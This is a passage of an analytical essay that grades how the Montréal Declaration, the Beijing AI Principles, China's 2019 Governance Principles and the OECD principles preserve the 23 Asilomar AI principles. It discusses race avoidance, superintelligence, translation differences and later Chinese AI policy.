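The declaration's largest addition to the Asilomar principles was democratic scrutiny. Clause 5.6 gives citizens the opportunity to deliberate on the objectives and limits of use of public AI systems that significantly affect their lives. The closest Asilomar principle called for an exchange between researchers and policy-makers, with no role for anyone else.

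### Why a text made with citizens left out races

The experts' 2017 draft never contained race avoidance, so the workshops did not remove it from the declaration. None of the draft's seven sentences mentions rival developers or states. The sentence on democracy called for "cooperation", but as part of public life, and the word is missing from the final principles. It remains to be explained why the experts left races out and why a year of discussion did not bring them in.

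The participants' concerns partly explain this. The team sorted the winter workshop discussions into 12 categories, such as privacy, consent and social justice, and none of them covers arms or races. But the organisers had written the stories, which were all about civilian life a few years ahead. In the online survey, however, one respondent expected AI to become cleverer than humans eventually, and another feared that armies, governments and corporations would use it for their own interests. When competition came up at the tables, participants wanted more of it. People at one Montréal table complained that the biggest technology companies were keeping new firms out. Unlike item 5, which treats competition as a hazard, clause 7.6 treats it as a protection and calls for a range of providers in each type of service to prevent monopolies.

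The fact that no government negotiated the text is a weaker explanation. No government negotiated the Asilomar list either, and it still included item 18. Item 5 applies to development teams, so it requires no government involvement, and Montréal had many developers. Joëlle Pineau, one of the drafters, directed Facebook's AI laboratory in the city.

The text's local audience also seems at first to be a poor explanation. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists events at neighbourhood libraries and a Haitian community centre, but the declaration had international ambitions. It has been translated into several languages, including Chinese, and clause 8.5 calls for institutions and businesses in dangerous sectors to publish their systems' faults "on a global scale". For item 5, "dropped" is more accurate than "altered". Clause 8.5 could generously be read as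 a form of cooperation on safety, but the duty is owed to the public and would be the same for a company with no rivals.

The local audience matters more because Bengio wrote that the principles were meant to form the basis of new laws. A law making every company test its products, as clause 8.3 requires, would make promises between companies unnecessary. It would not bind rivals abroad, and the team knew this, since its survey of earlier texts, including Asilomar, called international regulation "the elephant in the room" and questioned whether cooperation was feasible.

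The long-term items and item 23 are probably missing for another reason. The team's report describes intelligent machines as "tools developed to accomplish well-defined tasks". People who see AI that way have little reason to fear the race to superintelligence discussed at Asilomar.

### The tally

Two of these grades could reasonably change. Item 18 could be graded as kept on a broad reading of clause 9.3, and item 5 as altered on a generous reading of clause 8.5. Asilomar's request that rival developers cooperate on safety would still be missing.

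| Group | Kept | Altered | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation items | 0 | 2 (items 4, 18) | 2 (items 5, 23) | 4 |
| Long-term items | 0 | 1 (item 21) | 3 (items 19, 20, 22) | 4 |
| Common-value items | 11 (items 1, 6 to 8, 11 to 17) | 3 (items 3, 9, 10) | 1 (item 2) | 15 |
| All items | 11 | 6 | 6 | 23 |

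## The two Chinese texts of 2019

The Beijing AI Principles came out less than six months after the Montréal Declaration. Unlike the Declaration, they warn about AI races and use the terms "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Superintelligence". The national Governance Principles, which an expert committee under China's science ministry issued 23 days later, do neither. Both Chinese texts are short, so a grade often depends on a single phrase, and in several places the English versions do not quite match the Chinese.

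### The Beijing AI Principles against the 23 items

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* has seven principles on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Each has a heading and one to three sentences of text.

| Asilomar item | Nearest Beijing clause, in paraphrase | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Research Goal | Do Good: AI should benefit all mankind and the environment | Kept |
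| 2 Research Funding | Long-term Planning: encourage research on risks, with no mention of money | Altered |
| 3 Science-Policy Link | Harmony and Cooperation: governance that joins disciplines and sectors | Kept |
| 4 Research Culture | Open and Share: open AI platforms | Altered |
| 5 Race Avoidance | Harmony and Cooperation: cooperate on governance to avoid a "malicious AI race" | Altered |
| 6 Safety | Control Risks: keep improving systems so as to ensure safety and security | Kept |
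| 7 Failure Transparency | Be Ethical: make systems more traceable and auditable | Altered |
| 8 Judicial Transparency | Be Ethical: make systems more explainable, with no mention of courts | Altered |
| 9 Responsibility | Be Responsible: developers consider the effects of their products and act to reduce risks | Kept |
| 10 Value Alignment | For Humanity: research and development conforms to human values | Altered |
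| 11 Human Values | For Humanity, Be Diverse and Inclusive: dignity, freedom, rights and diversity | Kept |
| 12 Personal Privacy | For Humanity: sufficient respect for privacy | Altered |
| 13 Liberty and Privacy | For Humanity: sufficient respect for privacy, freedom and autonomy | Kept |
| 14 Shared Benefit | Be Diverse and Inclusive: benefit as many people as possible | Kept |
| 15 Shared Prosperity | Open and Share: share the benefits of AI to the greatest extent | Kept |
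| 16 Human Control | Control Risks, Informed-consent: controllable systems and informed users | Altered |
| 17 Non-subversion | None on civic processes | Dropped |
| 18 AI Arms Race | For Humanity: AI should not harm people | Altered |
| 19 Capability Caution | Long-term Planning: superintelligence as a subject for research | Altered |
| 20 Importance | Long-term Planning: consider strategic designs for the future | Altered |
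| 21 Risks | Long-term Planning: encourage continuous research on the risks of very advanced AI | Altered |
| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | None | Dropped |
| 23 Common Good | Do Good, Long-term Planning: benefit to all mankind, without the words on "one state" | Altered |

Many of the Beijing clauses ask developers to keep improving a quality of their systems, while the corresponding Asilomar items ask for the quality itself. This makes little difference on safety, because the Beijing clause says the improvements are to ensure that systems are safe and secure. The transparency clause gives no such purpose, and it introduces its list of improvements with the words "This may include". A company could make its software somewhat easier to trace each year and still not satisfy Asilomar's item 7, which asks only that it be possible to explain why a system injured someone.

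Item 10 concerns the goals and behaviour of autonomous systems while they are running. The Beijing clause applies human values to research and development, so a well-intentioned laboratory could satisfy it and still release a system that pursued the wrong goal.

The nearest clause to item 18 is a broad statement that nobody should use AI against human beings or to harm them. Read literally, it rules out any lethal use of AI, which goes much further than Asilomar. But it does not mention weapons or armed forces, and a government could stockpile autonomous weapons as a deterrent without using them. "Altered" is therefore the safer grade, as it was for the Montréal clause on the decision to kill.

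The Beijing AI Principles also cover subjects that the Asilomar list left out. The principle on employment recommends caution about applications that could have a huge effect on jobs. The Asilomar programme opened with this topic, but the list has no principle on it. Three principles concern the people who use AI, who should know enough to operate it properly and be trained to adapt to it. Under another, governance should match the state of the technology, so that rules do not hinder its proper use.

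| Group | Kept | Altered | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation items | 0 | 4 (items 4, 5, 18, 23) | 0 | 4 |
| Long-term items | 0 | 3 (items 19, 20, 21) | 1 (item 22) | 4 |
| Common-value items | 8 (items 1, 3, 6, 9, 11, 13 to 15) | 6 (items 2, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16) | 1 (item 17) | 15 |
| All items | 8 | 13 | 2 | 23 |

A strict reader could grade item 19 as dropped, because the Beijing text only treats superintelligence as worth studying and does not warn against assumptions about the limits of AI. Item 23 could be graded more generously, as kept, because the text mentions superintelligence and asks all AI to benefit "all mankind". Neither change would affect the main result, which is that Montréal kept more of the common values, but Beijing preserved something of all four cooperation items and of three of the four long-term ones.

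### "Malicious AI race"

The Beijing principle "Harmony and Cooperation" is the closest to item 5, Race Avoidance. It asks for cooperation to build a global governance "ecosystem" that crosses disciplines, sectors, organisations and regions. The cooperation is meant "to avoid malicious AI race", to share experience of governance, and to deal jointly with the effects of AI.

The English phrase is odd, since people seldom call a race malicious. It makes more sense as a translation, because the Chinese version probably uses 避免恶意竞争 (*bìmiǎn èyì jìngzhēng*), literally "avoid malicious competition". Chinese speakers mostly use 恶意竞争 for firms that sell below cost or sabotage their rivals, much as English speakers use "unfair competition".

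Chinese has a different word for a race or contest, 竞赛 (*jìngsài*), as in 军备竞赛, "arms race". A drafter who wanted to warn about laboratories or states rushing towards AGI could have used it. Tse (2019) used it in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, his slides for a conference that January, to translate "race" in the OpenAI charter's sentence about late-stage AGI development becoming a race without time for safety precautions.

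The Chinese version of the Future of Life Institute's list that mistranslated item 12, however, uses 竞赛 in the title of item 18 but gives item 5 the title 避免竞争, "avoid competition". It also mistranslates the phrase about corner-cutting as a warning against leaving openings in safety standards for someone to exploit. A person who read only this version would gather that competition was the problem, but not that haste was. Adding 恶意 ("malicious") to its title for item 5 gives the exact phrase that the Beijing text probably used. The match could reflect Asilomar's influence or be a coincidence, since 恶意竞争 is a stock expression.

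The business meaning fits some of the context, since an industry alliance endorsed the principles and another clause opposes data and platform monopolies. But commercial rivalry alone would hardly require a *global* governance system. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), Zeng Yi, the lead drafter, said at the launch that he expected the principles to bring cooperation among "organizations, institutions, and countries". The word 竞争 can also refer to competition between states. *人工智能全球合作不会是“零和博弈”* ("Global AI cooperation will not be a zero-sum game"), an undated opinion piece on the news site Huanqiu, uses it for countries competing over models and algorithms, and then recommends 良性竞争, "benign competition", among researchers. The academy itself published the English text with the word "race", for readers who would think first of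 the United States and China.

The clause most likely covers both firms and states, which makes it broader than item 5, which applies only to development teams. It also comes closer to addressing the race between countries that people discussed at Asilomar but did not write into the list.

The Beijing clause is much weaker than Asilomar's item 5 on what rivals must do. Item 5 was meant for well-meaning teams that skip safety tests for fear of losing time. If the fault lies in malice, as in the Beijing clause, those teams have nothing to correct, and a government that sees its own programme as defensive can continue at full speed while accusing its rival of racing. Two companies could sit on the same governance panel, deal honestly with each other, and both release barely tested systems. They would comply with the Beijing clause but breach item 5.

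Diluting the race clause weakens it more as a restraint than as evidence of spread, because even a diluted clause is rare enough to suggest contact with the Asilomar circle. OpenAI's charter is another possible source. According to the technology news site TechNode, OpenAI published it in English and Chinese in April 2018.

### Research on superintelligence

The last of the 15 principles, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". Augmented intelligence usually means AI that extends people's abilities. The principle also recommends considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

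The "Long-term Planning" principle in the Beijing AI Principles is compatible with items 20 to 23 in the Future of Life Institute's list but requires much less. Item 21 requires people to mitigate catastrophic risks as well as plan for them, and item 22 requires strict controls on self-improving systems. A laboratory could satisfy "Long-term Planning" by studying the risks of runaway self-improvement, then build a self-improving system with no special precautions. The principle's wording is also weaker. Research should be "encouraged" and designs "considered", whereas under item 22 self-improving systems "must be subject to" control.

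The Beijing text keeps item 23's goal of benefiting all humanity but leaves out the contrast with "one state or organization". A government could therefore build superintelligence to secure a permanent lead over every other country, distribute some medicines and cheap energy, and claim that all humanity had benefited.

The Beijing AI Principles turned Asilomar's demands into a research agenda. This was defensible in 2019, because nobody knew which controls would work on a system that did not exist, and research comes before regulation in most fields. Unlike the Montréal Declaration, the Beijing AI Principles plainly took the Asilomar worry seriously. TechNode's reviewer thought that acknowledging the risks of AGI and superintelligence gave the Beijing text more substance than the OECD's.

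### The national Governance Principles

The office that promotes China's national AI development plan created the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee. According to the committee's announcement, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), drafting the principles was its main task that year. The committee collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted various parties. The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance, which means adjusting rules as the technology changes.

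| Asilomar item | Nearest national clause, in paraphrase | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Research Goal | Principle 1: the common well-being of humanity as the goal of AI development | Kept |
| 2 Research Funding | 8: continued research on future risks, with no mention of money | Altered |
| 3 Science-Policy Link | 7: coordination between government departments, research institutions and others | Kept |
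| 4 Research Culture | 7: exchange and cooperation across disciplines and borders | Altered |
| 5 Race Avoidance | None on races; 3, on orderly competition, and 7, on common standards, come closest | Dropped |
| 6 Safety | Preamble, 5: ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable | Kept |
| 7 Failure Transparency | 5: gradually make systems auditable and traceable | Altered |
| 8 Judicial Transparency | 5: gradually make systems explainable and open to supervision | Altered |
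| 9 Responsibility | 6: developers and users have a strong sense of social responsibility and are accountable | Kept |
| 10 Value Alignment | 1: AI development conforms to human values | Altered |
| 11 Human Values | 1: respect for people's rights and interests | Altered |
| 12 Personal Privacy | 4: rights to know and to choose, and ways to withdraw permission | Altered |
| 13 Liberty and Privacy | 4: no illegal collection or use of personal information | Altered |
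| 14 Shared Benefit | 3: help for disadvantaged groups, and a narrower digital divide | Kept |
| 15 Shared Prosperity | 3: shared development and smaller regional gaps | Kept |
| 16 Human Control | 5: controllable systems | Altered |
| 17 Non-subversion | None on civic processes | Dropped |
| 18 AI Arms Race | None | Dropped |
| 19 Capability Caution | None | Dropped |
| 20 Importance | 8: anticipate the risks of more advanced AI | Altered |
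| 21 Risks | 8: continued research on the risks of more advanced AI | Altered |
| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | None | Dropped |
| 23 Common Good | 1, 8: AI always develops to the benefit of humanity, without the words on "one state" | Altered |

The national privacy clause is closer to item 12 than Beijing's, but its grade is still "altered", because a company could comply by explaining what it collects and stopping when a customer objects, yet refuse to let the customer see or correct its existing records. The national text departs further from item 13, which limits any use of personal data that unreasonably curtails liberty, because it opposes only *illegal* collection and use. The clause therefore gives people no protection where the law permits the authorities to monitor them closely.

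| Group | Kept | Altered | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation items | 0 | 2 (items 4, 23) | 2 (items 5, 18) | 4 |
| Long-term items | 0 | 2 (items 20, 21) | 2 (items 19, 22) | 4 |
| Common-value items | 6 (items 1, 3, 6, 9, 14, 15) | 8 (items 2, 7, 8, 10 to 13, 16) | 1 (item 17) | 15 |
| All items | 6 | 12 | 5 | 23 |

The grade for item 5, Race Avoidance, is the most debatable. The seventh principle is a poor match because nothing in the text connects cooperation with rivalry or haste. There is still a case for "altered", since the principle encourages companies, governments and institutes to coordinate on governance and calls for international standards, which might in time stop firms from cutting corners.

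### What the two English versions hide

Two English versions of the national text were circulating within days. One is DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a project now at Stanford that translates Chinese technology policy. The newspaper *China Daily* carried the other, which is on the website of the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019). The two versions differ from each other and from the Chinese original at several points that affect the grades.

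| Chinese | Literal gloss | DigiChina | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 开放有序竞争 | open and orderly competition | open and orderly competition | open and fair competition |
| 尊重人类权益 | respect humanity's rights and interests | respecting human rights | respecting human rights |
| 未来更高级人工智能 | future, more advanced AI | increasingly advanced AI | higher level of AI in the future |
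| 各国人工智能治理原则和实践 | each country's AI governance principles and practices | each country's principles and practices for AI governance | principles and practices of AI development in various countries |
| 有利于人类 | beneficial to humanity | beneficial to society | beneficial for human society |

The committee wrote 权益 instead of 人权, the usual Chinese term for human rights. 权益 covers legal rights and also interests, such as a consumer's or an employee's. The committee also left out the dignity and freedom that the Beijing text mentions. An English reader would probably grade item 11 as kept, but the Chinese wording is a good reason not to.

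The difference between the two texts on competition bears on how they treat AI races. The committee's call for "orderly" (有序) competition directly follows a demand to avoid data and platform monopolies, so the clause is about markets. In an orderly market, the authorities keep firms from destructive behaviour, which is close to what "malicious competition" means in business. The committee may therefore have kept the commercial half of the Beijing clause, but encouraged orderly competition instead of calling for malicious competition to be avoided. Its clause contains nothing that could apply to rivalry between states.

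### From a research institute to a government committee

The two texts differ most clearly on long-term risk. The Beijing AI Principles encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, to ensure that AI would always benefit society and nature. The committee's principles called for continued research on the potential risks of "more advanced AI" in the future, to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. The two sentences have the same structure and purpose, but the committee's uses a general phrase instead of three technical terms, two of them alarming. That phrase could also cover small improvements to existing software, such as face recognition.

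The committee's version is firmer in one way, since it calls directly for the research while the Beijing text only encourages it. But the eight principles do not make clear whether the Chinese government had committed itself to studying superintelligence.

The committee also added a condition that the Beijing text lacks. It supports an international framework "在充分尊重各国人工智能治理原则和实践的前提下" (on the premise of fully respecting each country's own principles and practices of AI governance). This is a problem for anyone who hopes that states will hold one another to a safety standard, because a country that does not test its most powerful systems thoroughly could answer any complaint by citing the condition. Still, governments often need such assurances before they will negotiate at all, and a framework that one country wrote for everyone would not last.

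The committee did not necessarily drop terms by editing the Beijing text. Its own drafting had begun earlier, with the online call for suggestions, and the two releases were only 23 days apart. Still, TechNode thought it very likely that the science ministry, which backs the academy, had approved the Beijing text before publication. If so, officials had seen the words "race" and "superintelligence" and did not mind an institute using them, but preferred to keep them out of a document from the ministry's own committee.

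The ministry had an obvious motive to avoid the subject of an AI race. The committee's parent office exists to advance a national plan for AI development, and the committee had to reconcile that plan with governance, as its preamble acknowledges. A research institute could criticize such a race without being asked whether its own government was taking part.

### Concern or image-building

TechNode's review, published soon after the launch, combines the two main readings of the Beijing text. The reviewer thought the drafters had a good record and wrote in good faith, but found the principles hard to take seriously given how the Chinese state was using AI. The review gave three examples. The government was running mass surveillance systems in regions with particular ethnic groups. In August 2018, researchers with Chinese state funding had published a paper on models that could identify a person's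 ethnicity. Alibaba, a member of the industry alliance that endorsed the principles, extended its smart-city system to Shanghai in May 2019, the month of the launch, with 1,100 facial-recognition cameras.

This evidence undermines the clauses on privacy, freedom and rights, and leaves little reason to credit the companies' endorsement of them. It has less bearing on the clauses about an AI race and the long term. A state can monitor its citizens and also fear losing control of a superintelligent machine, and the conduct of a ministry or a company doesn't show what a scientist at an institute believes.

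People who see the texts as image-building can also point to how officials presented them. At the academy's conference on 31 October 2019, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019), the vice-minister of science Li Meng said that the national principles showed China's "basic attitude" to developing responsible AI. He listed them among the achievements under the national plan, alongside 15 open innovation platforms and six pilot zones. The Huanqiu opinion piece goes further, offering the national principles to the world as a "中国方案", a "China solution" for cooperation on AI. The Beijing text was also aimed at readers abroad. The academy published in English, whereas Chinese companies, as TechNode observed, had mostly discussed AI ethics in Chinese for a domestic audience.

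Zeng Yi has responded to this reading himself. At a seminar in Beijing in September 2024, reported in China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024), he argued that countries work on AI safety because each faces risks it cannot fully anticipate, not to compete for international influence. His denial is weak evidence because he is an interested party and was speaking at an official event, but his record is stronger. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a commentator from the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, he was still discussing superintelligence after almost seven years on this unfashionable subject, and he argued for putting safety first while companies were racing to build it.

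The interview may have appeared because a call to slow down does little harm to a country whose rivals are ahead, which gives state newspapers every reason to print one. That doesn't explain why Zeng and his colleagues included superintelligence in a text in May 2019, when few foreign readers expected it and privacy and fairness would have earned just as much credit abroad. If they had cared only about image, the safest course would have been to write something like the national text.

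Sincere concern explains the long-term clause of the Beijing principles better than image-building does. The same is probably true of the race clause, which Zeng drafted after studying earlier lists, including Asilomar's. Image-building explains more of the national text, but officials who wanted China to look responsible could also have wanted systems that stayed under control, since a government has no use for a system it can't control.

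### The clauses in later Chinese policy

In September 2021 the committee issued its first follow-up, Ethical Norms, to put the 2019 principles into practice. Its announcement, reprinted by Sun Yat-sen University as *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2024), lists six basic requirements (human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, responsibility and ethical literacy) and, under them, 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The follow-up did not restore what the committee had left out in 2019, and none of the six basic requirements concerns relations between countries or very advanced AI.

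Xi Jinping's government presented its approach to AI governance internationally in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The official English version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), acknowledges that AI brings "unpredictable risks" and calls governance a common task for all countries. The ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, takes whole phrases from the expert committee's 2019 text. Both say that AI development should have the common well-being of humanity as its goal and social security and people's rights and interests (权益) as its premise, and that it should always move in a direction that benefits human civilisation. Both also call for a governance framework "with broad consensus", in almost the same words. However, the committee linked the promise about AI's direction to research on more advanced systems, while the Initiative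 puts it in a general paragraph about putting people first.

In the Initiative, the national text's respect for each country's practices grew into a full paragraph on sovereignty. Suppliers of AI must respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and nobody should use a technological advantage to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system. The Initiative also gives every country an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size, strength or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct the progress of others. This is a complaint about rivalry between states, a subject the 2019 committee had avoided, but it differs from the Asilomar and Beijing positions. Under Asilomar's Race Avoidance principle, competitors should slow down enough to be safe, whereas the Initiative calls on the leaders not to hold the others back. A country could invoke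 the Initiative while racing to catch up.

One sentence comes close to item 18, which the national text did not address. It says that all countries, "especially major powers" in a literal translation, should take a prudent and responsible attitude to developing and using AI in the military field. This covers far more than autonomous weapons, but a country can more easily claim to have such an attitude than to have ended an arms race.

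China submitted the Initiative again when a UN commission asked governments for their views on science and technology in the age of AI, as UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) records. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has a similar tone. In the translation by the newsletter Sinocism (2025), it opens by describing AI as an "international public good" that brings unprecedented risks and whose potential can be realised safely only through global cooperation. At the Shanghai conference that month, Premier Li Qiang warned more pointedly that without coordinated governance AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, according to a commentary in the Shanghai Municipal Information Office's *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025). His warning recalls item 23's "one state or organization", although Li was objecting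 to exclusion from the technology and item 23 concerns the purpose of building it.

Explicit warnings about a race between countries returned in speeches. At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang criticised "reckless competition among countries" and predicted that it would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, compiled such statements to show that China would cooperate, so its selection leaves out anything that points the other way. Even so, Ding's words are closer to the concern at Asilomar than the Beijing phrase was, because "reckless" describes competitors who take too little care, which a country can do without malice.

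The concern about very advanced AI later returned in a stronger form. A national standards committee issued China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework's future risks include AI that acquires resources on its own, replicates itself and tries to take control from people, which is closer to item 22 than anything in the two 2019 texts. The July 2026 edition of MIRI's list quotes Xi at that year's World AI Forum, calling on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

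Li Meng, who had presented the national principles as China's basic attitude in 2019, went further after leaving the ministry. At a forum in Beijing in March 2026, he said that AI should go from being the exclusive possession of "one country or one company" to being a global public good, and that people must firmly prevent it from gaining the ability to escape human control, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能治理* (2026). The first point is close to item 23 but covers all AI, not only superintelligence, and the second resembles the purpose of item 22. He also used the term "AGI", which the committee had avoided, but only to recommend moving beyond "AGI anxiety" towards the joint evolution of people and machines.

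## The OECD and G20 principles of 2019

The OECD Council's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of 22 May 2019 was the first set of AI principles that governments negotiated with one another. Eighteen days later, China accepted most of the same wording through the G20. The OECD text keeps some form of every common value on the Asilomar list but leaves out races between developers, autonomous weapons, catastrophic risk and superintelligence.

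### From expert group to Council vote

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, whose delegates come from national governments, decided to set up an expert group on AI. According to the background note that the OECD published with the text, the group was to scope principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". Many participants at Asilomar had worried about what extremely capable AI might do, whereas the OECD committee wanted people to use AI and feared that distrust would stop them.

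The group had more than 50 members from government, business, trade unions, civil society, universities and technical bodies. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and the committee. The members met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February, during the World Government Summit.

The experts did not write the final text, and government delegates had two chances to change or remove wording after the experts had finished. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describes the group as informal and its work as the groundwork for a proposal. The committee turned the group's final document into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The Council, in which each member country has an ambassador, adopted it in May at a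 meeting of ministers, and 42 governments accepted it.

### Five principles and five recommendations

The principles in Section 1 are mainly for AI actors, who include a system's developers and the organisations that deploy or operate it. The recommendations in Section 2 are for governments.

| Clause | Heading | Content, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as less inequality |
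| 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values |
| 1.3 | Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and help them understand and challenge its results |
| 1.4 | Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe throughout their life, trace their decisions and manage their risks |
| 1.5 | Accountability | Answer for the proper functioning of systems and for respecting the other principles |
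| 2.1 | Investing in AI research and development | Consider public investment and encourage private investment |
| 2.2 | Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Develop infrastructure and ways to share data and knowledge |
| 2.3 | Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Allow controlled experiments, and adapt regulation to encourage innovation and competition |
| 2.4 | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Train people, and support workers whom AI displaces |
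| 2.5 | International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Share knowledge, and develop common standards and metrics |

The grades below apply to the 2019 wording.

| Asilomar item | Nearest OECD clause, in paraphrase | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Research Goal | 1.1: beneficial outcomes for people and the planet | Kept |
| 2 Research Funding | 2.1: governments consider investing in research on trustworthy AI and its social, legal and ethical effects | Altered |
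| 3 Science-Policy Link | 2.5: open initiatives across sectors to gather long-term expertise | Kept |
| 4 Research Culture | 2.2, 2.5: governments promote the sharing of AI knowledge | Altered |
| 5 Race Avoidance | None on races; 2.5, on cooperating to advance the principles, comes closest | Dropped |
| 6 Safety | 1.4: robust, secure and safe systems throughout their life | Kept |
| 7 Failure Transparency | 1.4: traceable data and decisions, within the state of the art | Altered |
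| 8 Judicial Transparency | 1.3: people can understand and challenge results, with no mention of courts or auditors | Altered |
| 9 Responsibility | 1.5: AI actors answer for their systems and for respecting the other principles | Kept |
| 10 Value Alignment | 1.2: AI actors respect human rights and democratic values | Altered |
| 11 Human Values | 1.2: dignity, freedom, rights and diversity | Kept |
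| 12 Personal Privacy | 1.2: respect for privacy and data protection | Altered |
| 13 Liberty and Privacy | 1.2: respect for freedom, autonomy and privacy | Kept |
| 14 Shared Benefit | 1.1, 2.4: inclusion of underrepresented groups, and skills to use AI | Kept |
| 15 Shared Prosperity | 1.1, 2.4: less inequality, and a broad and fair share of the benefits | Kept |
| 16 Human Control | 1.2: safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" | Altered |
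| 17 Non-subversion | 1.2: respect for the rule of law and democratic values | Kept |
| 18 AI Arms Race | None | Dropped |
| 19 Capability Caution | None; the preamble only admits that future AI may be hard to foresee | Dropped |
| 20 Importance | None on very advanced AI | Dropped |
| 21 Risks | 1.4: systematic management of risks such as privacy, security and bias | Altered |
| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | None | Dropped |
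| 23 Common Good | None on superintelligence | Dropped |

| Group | Kept | Altered | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation items | 0 | 1 (item 4) | 3 (items 5, 18, 23) | 4 |
| Long-term items | 0 | 1 (item 21) | 3 (items 19, 20, 22) | 4 |
| Common-value items | 9 (items 1, 3, 6, 9, 11, 13 to 15, 17) | 6 (items 2, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16) | 0 | 15 |
| All items | 9 | 8 | 6 | 23 |

The OECD principles kept more items than either Chinese text but fewer than the Montréal Declaration. Of the four texts, only the OECD's kept every common value. It also kept item 17, on civic processes, which both Chinese texts left out.

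Two phrases cause much of the weakening. Principles 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 limit duties to what is "appropriate to the context", and principles 1.2 to 1.5 include the words "consistent with the state of art". Suppose a bank uses a neural network to reject loan applications, and no existing method can reveal why the network turned down a particular customer. The bank complies with the OECD text because it has done everything the state of the art allows. Under Asilomar item 7, it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm, so the bank ought not to use that network.

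There is a good case for both phrases. One text has to cover film recommendations and cancer diagnosis, and nobody can meet a requirement that no existing technique satisfies. As the state of the art advances, the same wording should also require more each year. Item 6 of the Asilomar list similarly requires systems to be verifiably safe only "where applicable and feasible". However, the OECD text leaves each company to judge what its own context requires, and a company under pressure to launch will tend to decide that it requires little.

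The OECD text comes close to item 2. It is the only one of the four to mention money for research on the "social, legal and ethical implications" of AI. The phrase is weak evidence of Asilomar's influence because it was already common. The Human Genome Project had funded research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics since 1990. The grade is "altered" because governments need only "consider" public investment, so a government that considered it and refused would comply.

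Clause 1.4 covers risk management but only lists privacy, digital security, safety and bias side by side. Unlike item 21, it does not require effort in proportion to the possible harm, and neither does Montréal's prudence principle.

### Cooperation as shared knowledge, standards and metrics

Under recommendation 2.5, governments should "actively co-operate" to advance the principles. They should share AI knowledge in the OECD and other forums, promote consensus-based global technical standards, and encourage internationally comparable metrics.

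The OECD's provision on sharing knowledge keeps part of item 4, Research Culture. It defines AI knowledge broadly, to include data, code, algorithms, models, know-how and best practices. But it places the duty to share on governments instead of researchers and developers, and the words "as appropriate" let a government withhold anything it considers sensitive. Sharing may also speed up a race, because code and models that help those who are behind test a system can also help them build one.

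Technical standards have more to do with item 5, Race Avoidance. With a common standard, two rival firms would know what counts as adequate testing, and outsiders could more easily notice when one of them skimped. However, item 5 assumes that standards exist and concerns the temptation to ignore them, which recommendation 2.5 does not address.

Figures on AI research and deployment in each country might reassure a government that had overestimated its rival's lead, or encourage it to compete for a higher ranking. The OECD text gives only one purpose for such evidence, which is to assess progress on the principles.

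"Dropped" is a better grade for item 5 than "altered" because the text never treats competition as a threat to safety. "Altered" would still be reasonable, since the principles that governments are to advance together include safety, and cooperation between governments on safety would normally count as an altered form of the item. China's national Governance Principles also include cooperation and common standards but don't mention races, and they were graded "dropped" for the same reason.

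### Trustworthiness as "a competitive parameter"

The OECD text mentions competition favourably. One aim listed in its preamble is to make the trustworthiness of AI "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The governments hoped that companies would compete over whose AI people could trust most. Under Recommendation 2.3, governments should adapt their rules to encourage "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI".

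Item 5 of the Asilomar principles allows firms to compete as long as they maintain their safety standards, and competition over trust could in theory give them a reason to do so. Suppose that testing delays a product and costs a firm $5 million in lost sales. If customers can't tell a tested product from an untested one, each firm does better by skipping the test, and only an agreement or a regulator can stop them. But if customers recognise the tested product and spend $8 million more on it, each firm gains $3 million by testing, whatever its rival does, and the two have no need to cooperate.

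This works only if customers can recognise a trustworthy system, which is hard when even the developers cannot fully explain how it behaves. The harm must also fall on the people who pay. A customer has little reason to pay extra for a system that refuses to help strangers make weapons, because the victims would be other people. And if the first firm to reach superintelligence expected to gain trillions of dollars, it would not slow down because customers would pay more for careful testing.

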